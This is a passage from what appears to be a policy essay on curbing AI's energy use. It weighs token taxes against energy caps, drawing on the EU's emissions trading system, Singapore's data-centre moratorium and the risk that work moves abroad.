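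A tax on tokens would raise the whole price of AI. At an elasticity of 1.11, a 10% tax would reduce use by about 10%, but it would give companies no extra reason to use less energy per token. *Position* (2026) proposes token taxes to address unemployment and inequality. In response to the objection that higher prices would keep people from using AI and deprive society of the productivity gains, it proposes delaying the tax until AI brings transformative economic growth. That may make sense for a tax meant to address AI's economic effects, but delaying a tax meant to limit energy use would postpone any energy savings.

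Wiesner and colleagues favour taxes high enough to cover environmental damage, so that people run energy-intensive AI only where its benefits exceed that cost. Such a tax would not guarantee a particular level of total energy use, because companies would pay it and keep expanding if AI became valuable enough.

### Caps

A cap limits total energy use directly. Wiesner and colleagues suggest limiting the energy available to data centres for training and inference, or giving people and institutions "compute budgets". Under a tight cap, efficiency gains would raise every data centre's output without changing its energy use, as at the 100 MW site. Efficiency would become more valuable to companies because it would be their only way to expand.

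The EU's emissions trading system, which limits the combined emissions of power plants and heavy industry, is the best evidence that a cap can work on a large scale. Companies must hold a permit for every tonne they emit, and they can trade permits. Their emissions have roughly halved since 2005, although the growth of subsidised renewable power also contributed. Electricity companies could replace coal with wind and solar farms and still sell as much electricity, but a data centre under an energy cap has no substitute for electricity, so it can only become more efficient or do less computing.

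The cap's designers would also have to decide which work continues. Wiesner and colleagues would prioritise uses such as cancer research and climate modelling over holiday planning, personalised advertising and entertainment. That would be hard to enforce, because the same model answers all these requests and a company may not know what a customer will do with the answer. With tradable permits, officials would not have to judge each use, but the permits would go to whoever could pay most, so an advertising company could outbid a university laboratory.

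Opponents object that a strict cap would slow useful work, and the delay could be large. Under the earlier assumptions for a severe shortage, three years' normal progress would take about six to 14 years if a laboratory's power stopped growing but its chips kept improving. A cap that allowed some growth would cause a shorter delay. Governments could exempt research, but training is expected to account for only about a fifth of American AI servers' power draw by 2030, so the cap would still cover most of the electricity unless they exempted inference too. A research exemption would be hard to police, because companies also use inference to generate training data and run experiments.

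A national cap can also move data centres abroad. Singapore stopped approving most new data centres from 2019 to 2022 because of pressure on its land and electricity. Developers built many in Johor, across the border in Malaysia, where they could still serve customers in Singapore. Demand was growing across the region, so developers would have built some of those sites anyway.

Suppose a country's cap cuts its AI energy use by 10 TWh a year, but 70% of the affected work moves abroad. The world saves 3 TWh if the new sites are equally efficient. If they use 20% more energy for the same work, it saves only 1.6 TWh, and emissions could rise if their electricity comes from coal. AI work can move more easily than most industries because its results can be sent over optical fibre. A country could charge for the energy used to provide imported AI services, but it would need reliable figures from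 data centres outside its jurisdiction.
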